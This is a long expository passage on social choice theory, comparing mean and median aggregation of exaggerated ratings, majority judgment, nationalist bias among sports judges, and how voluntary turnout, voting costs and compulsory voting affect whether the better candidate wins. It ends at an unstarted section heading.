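Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess how much a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible entry cards and took the median of the other 787 guesses. It was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the reported weight of 1,198. Galton treated the median as the voice of the people because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

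A week earlier Galton had made the general case in a letter to *Nature* called "One Vote, One Value". The letter was about juries setting damages and committees fixing grants, where each member should have an equal say, as the statistician Karl Pearson recounts in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. Galton wrote that the mean gives cranks power "in proportion to their crankiness", a phrase Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*. Suppose eleven jurors propose damages of £100 and a twelfth proposes £10,000. The mean is £925, while the median is £100.

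Galton's ox-weighing contest is weak evidence for the median. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found copying errors. With those corrected, the mean guess matched the ox's weight of 1,197 pounds, while the median was 1,208. Dropping the most extreme guesses from both ends before averaging would have made the result worse.

Galton's contestants had no reason to exaggerate, however, since only an accurate guess could win a prize. When a correspondent asked about the mean, Galton (1907) declined in *Ballot Box* to debate which measure is better in general, but repeated that juries and councils should use the median. The choice between mean and median may hardly matter when judges have no motive to exaggerate. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that the median forecast beat the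 mean 50.4% of the time in the contests it studied.

### Honest scores mixed with exaggerated ones

Suppose honest voters' scores for Hale follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60, which is what Hale deserves, and a standard deviation of 15. If 10% of all voters always give Hale 100, the mean becomes 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64, which is 4 points too high. The median rises by only about 2 points, because a score above the median has the same effect on it whether that score is 100 or 75.

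If another 10% always give Hale 0, the mean falls to 0.8 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 58, 2 points too low. Opponents have more room to exaggerate than supporters because a 0 is 60 points from the honest centre and a 100 is only 40. The median is exactly right because equal numbers of ballots at the top and bottom don't move the middle.

For the general case, let a share h of voters always give 100 and a share l always give 0, while the rest score honestly around μ with standard deviation σ. The median m is the score with half the ballots below it. Those ballots are all the zeros plus the honest scores below m, so

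l + (1 − h − l) Φ((m − μ)/σ) = ½

where Φ is the normal probability function used earlier. Solving for m gives

m = μ + σ Φ⁻¹((½ − l)/(1 − h − l))

The corresponding formula for the mean is μ + h(100 − μ) − lμ. With μ = 60 and σ = 15, the errors are:

| Always give 100 | Always give 0 | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | +4 | +2.1 |
| 10% | 10% | −2 | 0 |
| 30% | 0% | +12 | +8.5 |
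| 30% | 20% | 0 | +3.8 |
| 45% | 0% | +18 | +20 |

The median is usually more accurate than the mean, but not always. It is exact when supporters and opponents are equal in number, while the mean is exact when their exaggerations cancel out, which here takes three supporters for every two opponents. The median also fails abruptly. Its error exceeds the mean's when supporters approach half the electorate, and once they pass half, Hale's median is 100.

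The number of voters appears in neither formula, so a larger electorate reduces the random variation but not the errors these formulas give. The same is true of the shared bias in the formula for averaged estimates. If 10% of voters always give 100, the typical (root-mean-square) error with 100 voters is about 4.4 points for the mean and 3.0 for the median. With 10,000 voters, the figures are about 4.0 and 2.1.

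When everyone is honest, the median is less accurate than the mean because, as Pearson noted, it varies more from sample to sample. With 100 honest voters, the typical error is 1.5 points for the mean and 1.9 for the median. The median needs about 57% more voters to be as precise as the mean.

If the town knew the size of each camp, it could correct the result by taking the score at a different position in the list. If 10% of voters always give 100, the median of the honest scores lies 45% of the way up the list instead of halfway. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, mention a recent theorem of this kind, in which choosing the right position compensates for a known slant. Algorithms that discount partisan raters have to estimate the slant from the ratings themselves.

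### When everyone games the average

So far the honest voters have stayed honest while others pulled the mean away from them, but they have a reason to respond. Suppose three voters want Hale's grade to be 90, 70 and 60. Their honest mean is 73.3, which is too high for the third voter, who can bring it down to 60 by writing 20. The other two then raise their scores to 100, and the third drops to 0. The mean is now 66.7, and no voter can move it closer to the grade they want. The first two want it higher but already give 100, and the third wants it lower but already gives 0.

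Renault and Trannoy (2003) prove in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* that this process has only one possible equilibrium result, however many voters there are. Anyone who wants a higher result votes for the top of the scale, and anyone who wants a lower one votes for the bottom. Only voters who want exactly the equilibrium result might choose something in between.

In a large electorate the result is easy to find. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean of a pile of zeros and ones is the share of ones, and the people who write 1 are those who want more than the result. The result x therefore satisfies

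share of voters who want more than x = x

If the results that voters want are centred on 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15, x is about 0.57, because 57% of these voters want more than 0.57. The grade is only 3 points out on the 100-point scale, but the ballots are badly misleading, because 57% of voters give Hale full marks and 43% give nothing, although most privately put Hale between 45 and 75.

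The distortion is larger for very good and very bad candidates. Renault and Trannoy show that when all votes count equally, the result lies between the median of what voters want and the middle of the scale. If voters' wishes for Hale centred on 0.85 with the same spread, Hale would get about 0.75. Exaggeration pulls every mean grade towards 0.5, but the candidates stay in the right order as long as voters' wishes are equally spread out for each of them.

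Committed partisans, who would exaggerate anyway, also lose much of their advantage when everyone else exaggerates. If 10% of voters want Hale to get 1 whatever the evidence, the equilibrium result rises from about 0.573 to 0.585. That is just over 1 point out of 100, compared with 4 when everyone else is honest. The rise is smaller because some voters who had been pushing Hale's grade up now push it down.

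Renault and Trannoy assume that everyone knows what the others want. Voters without good polls could not tell which end of the scale to choose. A single voter also has little to gain in a large electorate, since one ballot among 10,000 moves the mean by at most 0.01 points on a 100-point scale. Trannoy cites a result that averaging meets a weaker standard of resistance to manipulation when there are many voters. A slight preference for honesty could then keep most voters truthful, and committed partisans would regain their 4 points.

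Renault and Trannoy recommend the average for dividing money, where pulling the result towards the middle can be fair. If 60% of a town want the whole school budget spent on schools in one language and 40% want it all spent on schools in another, the minority gets nothing under the median and 40% under the mean. This fairness argument doesn't apply to grades for competence, which don't need to be shared out between groups.

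### Why the median resists exaggeration, and when it gives way

Suppose five judges think a candidate deserves 40, 55, 60, 70 and 80. The mean is 61 and the median is 60. If the judge who favours 70 writes 100 instead, the mean rises to 67, much closer to 70. The median stays at 60 because the judge's score was already above it. This judge can move the median only by writing a score below 60, which would move it further from 70. The same reasoning applies to judges below the median, so none of the five can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

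The argument assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each judge has a preferred result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. Under this assumption, *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies every rule that treats judges alike, never picks a result that all of them would want to change, and never rewards a false report. Each of these rules takes the median of the judges' votes, sometimes with fixed extra votes added. There are always fewer extra votes than judges, and *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) calls them phantom voters.

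One of these rules gives the same result as the mean does when voters exaggerate. Renault and Trannoy's formula implies that when n voters exaggerate to move the mean toward what they want, the result is the median of the scores they truly want and n − 1 phantom votes spaced evenly along the scale. In the example with three voters, the phantom votes are 33.3 and 66.7. The median of these and the voters' true scores of 60, 70 and 90 is 66.7, the same figure the voters reached by exaggerating. A town could therefore get the same result from honest ballots by adding the phantom votes itself.

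In the laboratory, people report their preferences more honestly under the median, though not perfectly. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (2026), summarise two experiments on dividing a budget. In the first, more participants voted sincerely under the median than under the mean. In the second, participants misreported under every rule, but those who did stayed closer to their true wishes when the rule discarded more of the extreme scores.

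Moulin's theorem concerns the result that voters want, which may differ from the grade they believe is right. A committed supporter of Hale may privately think Hale deserves 60 but want Hale's grade to be 100. That voter reports a preference truthfully by writing 100, and the median gives them no reason to write 60 instead. The median only limits the effect of the ballot, since a score of 100 has no more effect on it than a score of 65, which is why the median in the first row of the table still moved by 2 points.

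On a scale with few grades, exaggerators may not move the median at all. Dietrich and List prove a version of Condorcet's theorem for the median. If judges are independent and alike, and each overrates a candidate less than half the time and underrates them less than half the time, the median grade is almost surely correct in a large group. Suppose Hale deserves "Good", and each honest judge has a 40% chance of saying so, a 30% chance of going too low and a 30% chance of going too high. The median settles on "Good" although most judges are wrong. If 10% of judges always give the top grade, 63% of the ballots (70% of the honest 90%) are still at or below "Good", and the median stays there. It moves up only when the exaggerators exceed about 29%.

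Like the original theorem, this one fails when a shared error misleads most judges. The median also runs into trouble when voters grade several connected qualities. Suppose a town defines a candidate's overall grade as the average of competence and honesty, and three voters give these scores:

| Voter | Competence | Honesty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
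| Median | 70 | 60 | 50 |

Each voter's grades are consistent, but the median grades are not, because the average of 70 and 60 is 65, which differs from the median overall grade. The town could calculate the overall grade from the other two medians, but then a voter who cares only about the overall grade has a reason to misstate their grades for competence or honesty. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more items are connected in this way, no rule can always be consistent, treat voters and opinions evenly, and prevent manipulation.

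### Majority judgment

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki set out a voting system based on the median, called majority judgment, in a 2007 article and a 2011 book. Voters grade every candidate in words, such as "Excellent", "Very good", "Good", "Acceptable", "Poor" and "Reject". The candidate with the highest median grade, known as the majority grade, wins. If two candidates tie, officials remove one median grade from each and compare the new medians, repeating this until they differ. Dietrich and List justify the median on democratic grounds, as Galton did. With an odd number of voters, it is the only grade that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low.

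Voters in an election usually care more about who wins than about the exact grades, which Moulin's theorem doesn't account for. Suppose Brandt's median is above Hale's, and a voter thinks Hale is better. By exaggerating, this voter can raise Hale's median only if their honest grade for Hale is no higher than Hale's median, and can lower Brandt's median only if their honest grade for Brandt is no lower than Brandt's median. Both conditions can't hold, because the voter would then have graded Brandt above Hale. The voter can therefore move at most one of the two medians, whereas under the mean they can move both candidates' scores.

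The main objection is that majority judgment can reject a candidate whom almost everyone prefers:

| Voters | Grade for Hale | Grade for Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Excellent | Very good |
| 50 | Acceptable | Poor |
| 1 | Acceptable | Very good |

Hale's median is "Acceptable" and Brandt's is "Very good", so Brandt wins, although 100 of the 101 voters rated Hale higher. Defenders can reply that the grades are supposed to have a common meaning, and that 51 people called Brandt very good. The strength of that reply depends on how far voters share that meaning. If the second group gives everybody lower marks, their comparison of the two candidates is better evidence than the grades they chose.

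Extra support can also hurt a candidate. Suppose three voters all grade Hale "Good", and grade Brandt "Very good", "Acceptable" and "Acceptable". Hale wins with the higher median grade. Two more voters then grade Hale "Excellent" and Brandt "Very good". Hale's median is still "Good", but Brandt's rises to "Very good", so Brandt wins even though both new voters preferred Hale.

Suppose 35% of a town's voters give Brandt 100 and Hale 0, 25% do the reverse, and the remaining 40% are unaligned and score honestly. The honest scores have a standard deviation of 15 around what each candidate deserves, which is 60 for Hale and 50 for Brandt. The mean scores are 49 for Hale and 55 for Brandt, so the worse candidate wins. The medians are 55.2 for Hale and 54.8 for Brandt, so Hale wins narrowly. For Hale to win in a large electorate, Hale's true score has to exceed Brandt's by more than 25 points under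 the mean and by more than about 9.6 under the median.

An ordinary vote does better than either. If unaligned voters' errors about the two candidates are independent, Hale needs a gap of only about 6.8 points for enough of them to rank Hale first. If some unaligned voters grade both candidates harshly and others grade both leniently, the required gap is smaller still, because each voter's harshness or leniency cancels out when they compare the two. When partisans exaggerate as much as possible, the median undoes most of the harm that scoring causes, but it doesn't improve on an ordinary vote.

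If the unaligned voters also give 100 to their favourite and 0 to the other, all three methods elect the same candidate. Each candidate's mean score is then their share of the vote, and the median is 100 for whoever has more than half, so majority judgment becomes an ordinary majority vote.

### Judges with a favourite

Sports judging is one of the few settings where researchers can measure exaggeration, because several judges score the same performance and researchers know which judges share the competitor's nationality. Until 2002, figure skating placed skaters by the median of the ranks the judges gave them, so a skater whom five of nine judges put first would win even if the other four put them last.

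Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, reports that skating judges scored their compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did, based on the typical standard deviation of scores for a single performance. The other judges also gave a skater higher scores when the skater's country had a judge on the panel. Each raised their score about a third as much as the compatriot judge did, but with about seven of them on a panel, they accounted for 70 to 75% of the skater's total advantage. National taste could explain why judges favor their compatriots' style, but not why judges from other countries give higher scores when a judge from the skater's country is present.

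The likelier explanation is vote trading. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed beforehand to put a Russian pair first, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge said the French federation had pressed for the vote in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but later withdrew the statement. Zitzewitz's earlier data, which did not include that competition, fitted a pattern of two blocs, one of France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine and the other of Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States.

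The median protects the result from a minority of judges but lets any organised majority decide it. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, concludes that skating discarded extreme opinions too aggressively, which wasted information and may have made vote trading easier. Five judges on a panel of nine could decide the result together, however strongly the other four disagreed.

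Ski jumping judges also favoured their compatriots, but the other judges compensated by marking those jumpers a little lower, according to *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014). Ski jumping's central body picked the judges with the weakest record of national bias, while skating's national federations tended to pick those with the strongest.

Later work supports only part of this contrast. The same researchers who summarised the budget experiments studied about 15,000 jumps between 2010 and 2017, and *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022) reprints their abstract. They confirmed the home bias, which was larger among judges from more corrupt countries, but found no significant change in the other judges' scores. Compensation may have faded, or it may have been too small to detect. In *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias*, Scholten, Schneemann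 and Deutscher found that World Cup judges gave better marks to compatriots and to jumpers from culturally similar countries. Small biases can still matter. According to Science Norway, the Norwegian jumper Halvor Egner Granerud lost a world title in 2020 by half a point.

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union stopped publishing which judge gave which score. Anonymity was supposed to let judges break a corrupt bargain without their partners finding out, but it also kept journalists and rival teams from spotting biased judges. Zitzewitz could no longer compare individual judges, but could still compare a skater's scores with and without a compatriot on the panel. The advantage of having a compatriot there grew by about 20%. That increase is not statistically significant, but the average panel had grown from 8 to 11 judges, which should have diluted the compatriot's influence.

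In the 2003–04 season, skating began phasing in a points system that averages the judges' marks after dropping the highest and lowest. A compatriot on the panel still added about 0.6 points to an average total of 59. The whole gain came from the judges' subjective marks and none from the fixed points for a programme's difficulty, so the skaters were probably performing no better. A compatriot judging a different event at the same competition helped about a quarter as much, which suggests that some vote trading continued. Zitzewitz can't tell whether panels with or without a compatriot were fairer, since a compatriot might be offsetting a prejudice against the skater. The skating union ended anonymous judging in 2016.

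Freestyle skiing provides a more direct test of dropping extreme scores. In halfpipe competitions, judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until 2018, a run's result was the mean of five judges' scores. From the 2018–19 season, panels had six or seven judges, and officials dropped the highest and lowest scores. Krumer and colleagues compared 29,383 scores from before and after the change.

Dropping the highest and lowest scores limits how much a biased judge can change the result, but exaggerating can still help. Suppose five judges give a run 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88, and the sixth honestly thinks it deserves 84. If the sixth writes 84, the result is 84 whether or not the extremes are dropped. If the sixth writes 100, the plain mean rises to 86.7. With the extremes dropped, the result rises only to 85, because the 100 is struck out but the 88 now counts. Writing 88 would have the same effect,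 and everyone can see the struck-out 100 on the results sheet.

Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel did, and gave them the panel's highest score 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Afterwards the bias was 0.125 points, no longer distinguishable from zero. But the 0.240-point drop has a standard error of 0.168, so it could be due to chance. In men's finals the bias fell from 0.635 to 0.105 points, a significant drop, while in women's finals it hardly changed.

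Bias fell by 66% overall, and Krumer and colleagues calculate that the larger panel alone could explain at most a 20% reduction. In the season after the new scoring rule, officials gained an automatic alert for scores far from the rest of the panel. This may also have discouraged favouritism, and its effect is harder to rule out. Part of the pressure on these judges comes from having their names beside their scores, a pressure that voters with a secret ballot don't face.

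## How turnout changes the weight of partisan votes

In most countries voters can stay at home, so a partisan who would never vote for the rival party can still respond to a weak candidate from their own party by not voting. If enough partisans do so, the count reflects the candidates' quality even though every ballot follows party lines.

Krishna and Morgan (2011) turned this idea into a theorem in *Overcoming Ideological Bias in Elections*. In their model, voters know each candidate's ideology, have imperfect information about competence, and care enough about ideology that anyone who votes supports their own side. If voting is compulsory, the larger side always wins. If voting is voluntary and takes some effort, turnout adjusts so that a large election always produces the best outcome for the voters in total.

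### When the smaller side has the better candidate

Suppose 60% of a town supports Brandt's party and 40% supports Hale's. Hale would be the better mayor by q, and each voter values a victory for their own party at v (2B in the earlier threshold), which is larger than q. A Brandt supporter gains only v − q if Brandt wins instead of Hale, because Brandt is the worse mayor. A Hale supporter gains v + q if Hale wins instead of Brandt.

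If the share of each side that votes is proportional to its gain, Hale wins when

0.4(v + q) > 0.6(v − q), which means q > 0.2v

The same inequality determines which result is better for the town as a whole. If Hale wins, the 40% gain 0.4(v + q) in total and the 60% lose 0.6(v − q). The town therefore elects Hale exactly when Hale's supporters gain more than Brandt's supporters lose. Electing Hale is a failure by the informed-majority standard, since 60% of the town would still prefer Brandt, but that standard does not account for how much each voter cares.

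The proportional rule ignores the fact that a vote for the candidate who is behind is more likely to be pivotal, because that candidate is more likely to be one vote short than one vote ahead. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, study this underdog effect in a companion model without competence, where voters differ only in how strongly they prefer one side. The underdog's supporters turn out more, which narrows the gap but cannot reverse it. If Hale's side had more to gain in total but expected fewer votes, its supporters would also be more likely to be pivotal, so they would cast more votes than Brandt's, contradicting the assumption that they expected fewer.

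We can work out the size of the effect for a large election in which voting costs are spread evenly upwards from zero. Let W be the ratio of the two sides' total gains and R the ratio of their votes. A vote for the leading side is 1/√R times as likely to be pivotal as a vote for the other, so R = W/√R, which gives R = W^(2/3). Hale's share of the vote is then:

| Hale's advantage | Everyone must vote | Turnout proportional to gain | With the underdog effect |
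|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 43.3% |
| 0.1v | 40% | 44.9% | 46.6% |
| 0.2v | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3v | 40% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| 0.5v | 40% | 66.7% | 61.4% |

### What the result needs

The example assumes that everyone knows q, whereas voters in the 2011 theorem have imperfect information. Suppose one candidate is better by 0.5v, the two are equally likely to be the better one, and private signals are right 75% of the time. A voter whose signal favors Hale estimates Hale's advantage at 0.25v, and a voter whose signal favors Brandt estimates it at −0.25v. If Hale is better, voters' estimates average only 0.125v. That is less than 0.2v, so Hale would lose with about 46% of the vote.

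Voters who consider what a near-tie would imply do better. Brandt's lead is wider when Brandt is the better candidate, so a near-tie suggests that Hale is better and raises every voter's estimate of Hale's advantage. The estimates settle when a near-tie is about three times as likely if Hale is better as if Brandt is. Voters with a signal for Hale then estimate the advantage at 0.4v, and the others estimate it at zero. The average is 0.3v if Hale is better and 0.1v if Brandt is, so by the proportional rule Hale wins with 55% of the vote in the first case and loses with 45% in the second.

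In the 2012 model, voters on the same side can care by different amounts. If 90% of voters prefer one candidate and the other 10% care more than nine times as strongly, the 10% win a large election. This result holds only under simple majority rule. If Hale needs two thirds of the vote, each vote for Brandt cancels two for Hale. A vote for Brandt is then also about twice as likely to be pivotal, so more of Brandt's supporters vote. Together, these two effects give Brandt's supporters four times the weight. In the town, Hale would have to be better by about 0.71v to win, instead of 0.2v.

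Voters also need a fairly good idea of how large each side is. In the 2012 model, turnout depends on the average size of the two sides, not their actual size on election day. Suppose Hale is better by 0.3v and Hale's side makes up 40% of the town on average, though the share varies. Hale is then the better choice for the town whenever that share exceeds 35%, but wins only when it exceeds about 37.5%. Krishna and Morgan prove that such mistakes disappear as uncertainty about the size of each side shrinks. The published version, *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan 2015), gives conditions under which the best outcome is certain and shows that an election can miss it when those conditions don't hold.

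The easiest assumption to check is that voting is equally burdensome for both sides. In *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias*, Berry, Cox and Haile (2026) used US House elections from 2016 to 2020 to estimate how burdensome different people find voting. People who found it more burdensome tended to favour Democrats. State voting policies accounted for only a modest share of the burden, but Berry and colleagues estimate that this was enough to determine which party held the majority in some years.

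Unequal voting costs distort the result in favor of the candidate whose supporters face lower costs. If voting costs Hale's supporters 50% more than Brandt's, a third fewer of them vote at any given gain, and Hale needs an advantage of about 0.38v. If Brandt's supporters face the higher costs, Hale wins with any advantage.

### Why so many people vote

In this theory, people vote because they might change the result, but in a large electorate that chance is so small that it is hard to explain why anyone votes. The economist Anthony Downs described this paradox of voting in 1957.

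Suppose each voter would give up 100 hours to see their candidate win, voting takes between zero and one hour, and the race is even. With n people voting, the chance that one person's vote changes the result is about 1/√(2πn). If people vote when 100 hours times this chance exceeds the time voting takes them, turnout is about 54% in a town of 10,000 and 25% in a city of 100,000, but only 2.5% in a country of 100 million. Krishna and Morgan prove that turnout always falls towards zero in this way as the electorate grows, although the number of voters keeps rising. In American presidential elections, however, turnout has mostly been above half.

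The usual repair adds a sense of duty. Political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed in 1968 that a person votes if

pV + D ≥ G

Here p is the chance that one vote decides the election, V is the gain from winning, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and G is the burden of voting. In a large country pV is close to zero, so people vote if their D exceeds their G. If a sense of duty is equally common on both sides and unrelated to the candidates, turnout no longer depends on the candidates' quality, and the larger party wins as it would under compulsory voting.

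Turnout can still respond to quality if people enjoy supporting a candidate they think well of. Lo Prete and Revelli (2015), in *Voter Turnout and City Performance*, model such voters, who weigh ideology and quality against the trouble of voting and don't expect to change the result. They find that making voting more trouble reduces turnout but can make the better candidate more likely to win.

For example, suppose half of each side would vote if their gain were v, and turnout is proportional to the gain. If Hale is better by 0.3v, 35% of Brandt's supporters and 65% of Hale's vote, so Hale wins by 26% of the town to 21%. Now suppose the town halves the time and effort needed to vote, which would double turnout on each side if there were enough supporters. Turnout among Brandt's supporters doubles to 70%, but turnout among Hale's can rise only to 100%. Brandt now wins by 42% of the town to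 40%, although total turnout has risen from 47% to 82%.

### Rough beliefs about mattering

People may also vote because they overestimate the chance that their vote will decide the result. Meir and Ghalme (2026), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, cite a field experiment in which people greatly overestimated the chance of a close result. In their model, voters share a rough estimate of the chance that one vote will be decisive, based on the turnout and margin they expect. Each person votes if that chance exceeds their cost of voting, minus the value they place on voting as a duty, divided by what they stand to gain from the result.

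Suppose voters who expect a tie think their votes matter however large the electorate is, but voters who expect a clear margin stop thinking so when the electorate is large. A large election then has equilibria in which many people vote, and the result is almost tied in all of them. For example, suppose that in a country of 100 million voters, 60 million prefer Hale and 40 million prefer Brandt. All of Brandt's supporters always vote, as do 10 million of Hale's. Hale's other 50 million supporters have voting costs spread evenly from 0 to 1. If those with costs below 0.6 vote, each candidate gets 40 million votes. If Hale's margin were much wider, people would think their votes unnecessary and stay home, so turnout settles only slightly above the level that produces a tie.

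Whether Hale wins depends on how large "slightly" is. Let m be Hale's expected lead as a share of the n votes cast, and let the belief that one's vote matters be 1/(m^α × √n), up to some maximum, where α measures how steeply this belief rises as the race tightens. Turnout settles when the belief equals about 0.6.

| α | Hale's expected lead among 80 million votes | Chance that Hale wins |
|---|---|---|
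| 0.5 | About 3 votes | 50% |
| 1 | About 15,000 | 95% |
| 2 | About 1.1 million | Practically certain |

If people respond strongly to a tightening race, a margin of about 1.4% is enough to keep Hale's supporters voting, and Hale wins. If they respond weakly, they keep voting only when the race is practically tied, and chance decides the winner. At α = 1, Hale wins about 95% of the time, however large the country is. More generally, if the belief falls with n^β instead of √n, the majority's candidate is sure to win a large election only if β/α is below one half. Meir and Ghalme reverse this condition in one passage, but their formula and simulation match the table.

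The model has another stable equilibrium. If Hale's casual supporters expect a clear result, only the people who always vote turn out. Brandt then wins by 40 to 10, which confirms the expectation. The candidate most people prefer can therefore lose badly because people didn't expect a close election.

### Voting costs in the middle

Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada (2025) find in *No Midcost Democracy* that lowering the cost of voting does not always bring the result closer to what the majority wants. In their model, some people always vote, while the rest vote only if their chance of changing the result justifies the cost, which is the same for everyone. The paper calls those who always vote partisans, but they have the same mix of preferences as everyone else.

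Suppose 60% of a town of 1,000 prefer Hale, and 200 people always vote, 120 for Hale and 80 for Brandt. When the cost of voting is between about 1.4% and 2.6% of what a voter gains if their candidate wins, the town can end up in an equilibrium where each candidate has an even chance of winning. At a cost of 2%, each gets about 199 votes, because 16% of Hale's supporters who don't always vote turn out, compared with 37% of Brandt's. None of these voters gains by changing their behavior, because a tie is just likely enough to make voting worth the effort.

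The same cost also allows a better equilibrium, in which only the habitual voters turn out and Hale wins more than 99% of the time. At every cost, there is an equilibrium that elects the majority's candidate, and only costs in the middle range can also lead to a coin toss. Gersbach and colleagues therefore recommend that a government choose a higher cost if the lowest achievable one falls in this range.

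The range depends heavily on the size of the electorate, because the chance of a tie is inversely proportional to the square root of that size. If a victory is worth $10,000 to each voter, the range is about $140 to $260 in the town of 1,000 and $4.50 to $8 in a city of a million with the same proportions. A trip to the polls that costs someone $6 in time is harmless in the town but falls inside the range in the city.

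The advice to keep costs high also depends on habitual voters wanting the same things as everyone else. If Brandt led among them by 120 to 80, high costs would elect Brandt even though 60% of the town prefers Hale. Berry and colleagues found that people with high perceived costs lean towards one party, which suggests that this risk is real.

### When turnout depends on who is better

Earlier models without voting costs showed that abstention can help a large electorate when uninformed voters leave the decision to informed ones. Those models assumed that turnout would otherwise be the same whichever candidate was better. *Information Aggregation in Poisson-Elections* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) drops this assumption. For example, an official's competence may affect how much news coverage an election gets, and hence how many people hear about it.

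Suppose all voters are unaligned and their signals are right 55% of the time. About 1,000 people vote if Hale is better and 2,000 if Brandt is better, but no voter knows the turnout. A vote is more likely to be decisive when turnout is low, and turnout is low when Hale is better, so voters who imagine casting the deciding vote lean towards Hale. Ekmekci and Lauermann call this the participation curse.

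In one equilibrium, voters with a signal for Brandt vote for Hale about 38% of the time, and those with a signal for Hale always do. Hale wins 72 to 28 when Hale is the better candidate and 66 to 34 when Brandt is. The lead is narrower when Brandt is better, but twice as many people vote then, so a near-tie is about equally unlikely in both cases. Voters with a signal for Brandt are therefore indifferent between voting for Hale and voting for Brandt, and have no reason to change. In another equilibrium, they vote for Hale only 1 or 2% of the time, and the better candidate almost always wins.

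Ekmekci and Lauermann prove that a good equilibrium always exists, but that bad ones also exist whenever expected turnout depends on the truth. The bad equilibrium in the example is fragile because a few more votes for Hale would make everyone lean further towards Hale. But bad equilibria can be stable when some voters receive very strong evidence. Allowing people to abstain does not remove them.

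Someone with a stake in the result may be able to produce this pattern on purpose. In *Manipulated Electorates and Information Aggregation* (2014), Ekmekci and Lauermann study an organiser who knows which policy is better for the voters but wants the same policy either way, and who pays to recruit voters who can't see how many others there are. As recruiting becomes cheaper, there are equilibria in which the organiser gets that policy even when it is worse for the voters.

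In the example, an organiser who wants Hale to win faces a closer race when Brandt is better, and must recruit about twice as many voters to make an upset equally unlikely. That produces the turnout of 1,000 when Hale is better and 2,000 when Brandt is, which led voters to favour Hale. The organiser only needs to control how many people vote, and doesn't need false statements or partisan voters. This would fail if voters could see the turnout, because they could infer from it which candidate was better. Real voters learn something about turnout from polls and news reports, but to make that inference they would also have to know how turnout relates to the candidates' quality.

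### Does compulsory voting elect worse candidates?

In the 2011 theorem, compulsory voting makes competence irrelevant because everybody votes for their own side. *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* raises a different concern, that compelling people with little interest in politics to vote adds random votes, which make the less popular candidate more likely to win.

Random votes largely cancel out, as in the miracle of aggregation, so they matter mainly in small or very close elections. If each of 10,000 willing voters has a 51% chance of voting for Hale, adding 10,000 people who choose at random lowers Hale's chance of winning from about 98% to 92%. With a million voters of each kind, Hale's chance hardly changes.

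Some reluctant voters don't choose a candidate. Compulsory voting in Austria raised the share of invalid ballots, according to the World Economic Forum's *The impact of compulsory voting on turnout and policy* (2016). For every ten people the law brought to the polls, between 1.5 and 3 cast an invalid ballot. The rest chose a candidate, but these figures don't measure how carefully.

In *Does Compulsory Voting Affect How Voters Choose?*, Singh tested whether compelled voters use different criteria. Singh used age limits on compulsory voting to compare people who had to vote with similar people who did not have to, and asked both groups to choose between invented candidates. The law raised turnout, but Singh found no evidence that the groups chose differently. This doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem, in which everyone supports their own side whether or not voting is compulsory. Compulsion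 matters there only because it brings out a weak candidate's supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home.

The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government concludes from the wider research that compulsory voting makes voters more representative of the electorate and probably moves results to the left, but finds little evidence that it makes people better informed. These findings concern voters, ballots and policy, so they are only indirect evidence about the competence of the people elected.

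A direct test would compare the records of officials elected before and after a place adopted or dropped compulsory voting. Austria, for example, removed its federal requirement in 1992. Even then, parties might respond to the change by nominating different candidates. A party whose supporters have to vote has less reason to worry that a weak nominee will keep them at home.

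## Ballots and ratings designed to separate quality from party

Using median scores limits the effect of exaggerated ratings, and voluntary voting lets lukewarm partisans stay at home, but neither collects the evidence voters have about the candidates. Other designs try to collect it by adding questions to the ballot, adjusting ratings for the rater's politics, or letting voters delegate their vote to someone better informed. All of them face a limit that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973.

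### What any design is up against

Gibbard's theorem covers every fixed procedure for turning ballots into a result, whether people rank the candidates, grade them or name one. If at least three results are possible and no single person can dictate the result, some voter's best ballot depends on how others vote.

Suppose Moss joins Hale and Brandt in the race for mayor, and a voter prefers Moss to Hale and Hale to Brandt. If the other votes split 450 for Hale, 450 for Brandt and 100 for Moss, this voter should name Hale to break the tie. If they split 450 for Moss, 450 for Brandt and 100 for Hale, the voter should name Moss. In a lottery, where officials draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate on it, nobody has a reason to lie, but a candidate with 10% support has a 10% chance of winning.

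In a majority vote between two candidates, partisans know whom they want, so they never gain by voting for the other candidate. Unaligned voters want the better candidate but don't know who that is, so their best vote depends on what a near-tie among the other voters would imply about quality. Voting honestly may therefore not be the best choice for unaligned voters, even though their ballots could reveal more about quality than partisans' ballots do.

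### The surprisingly popular answer

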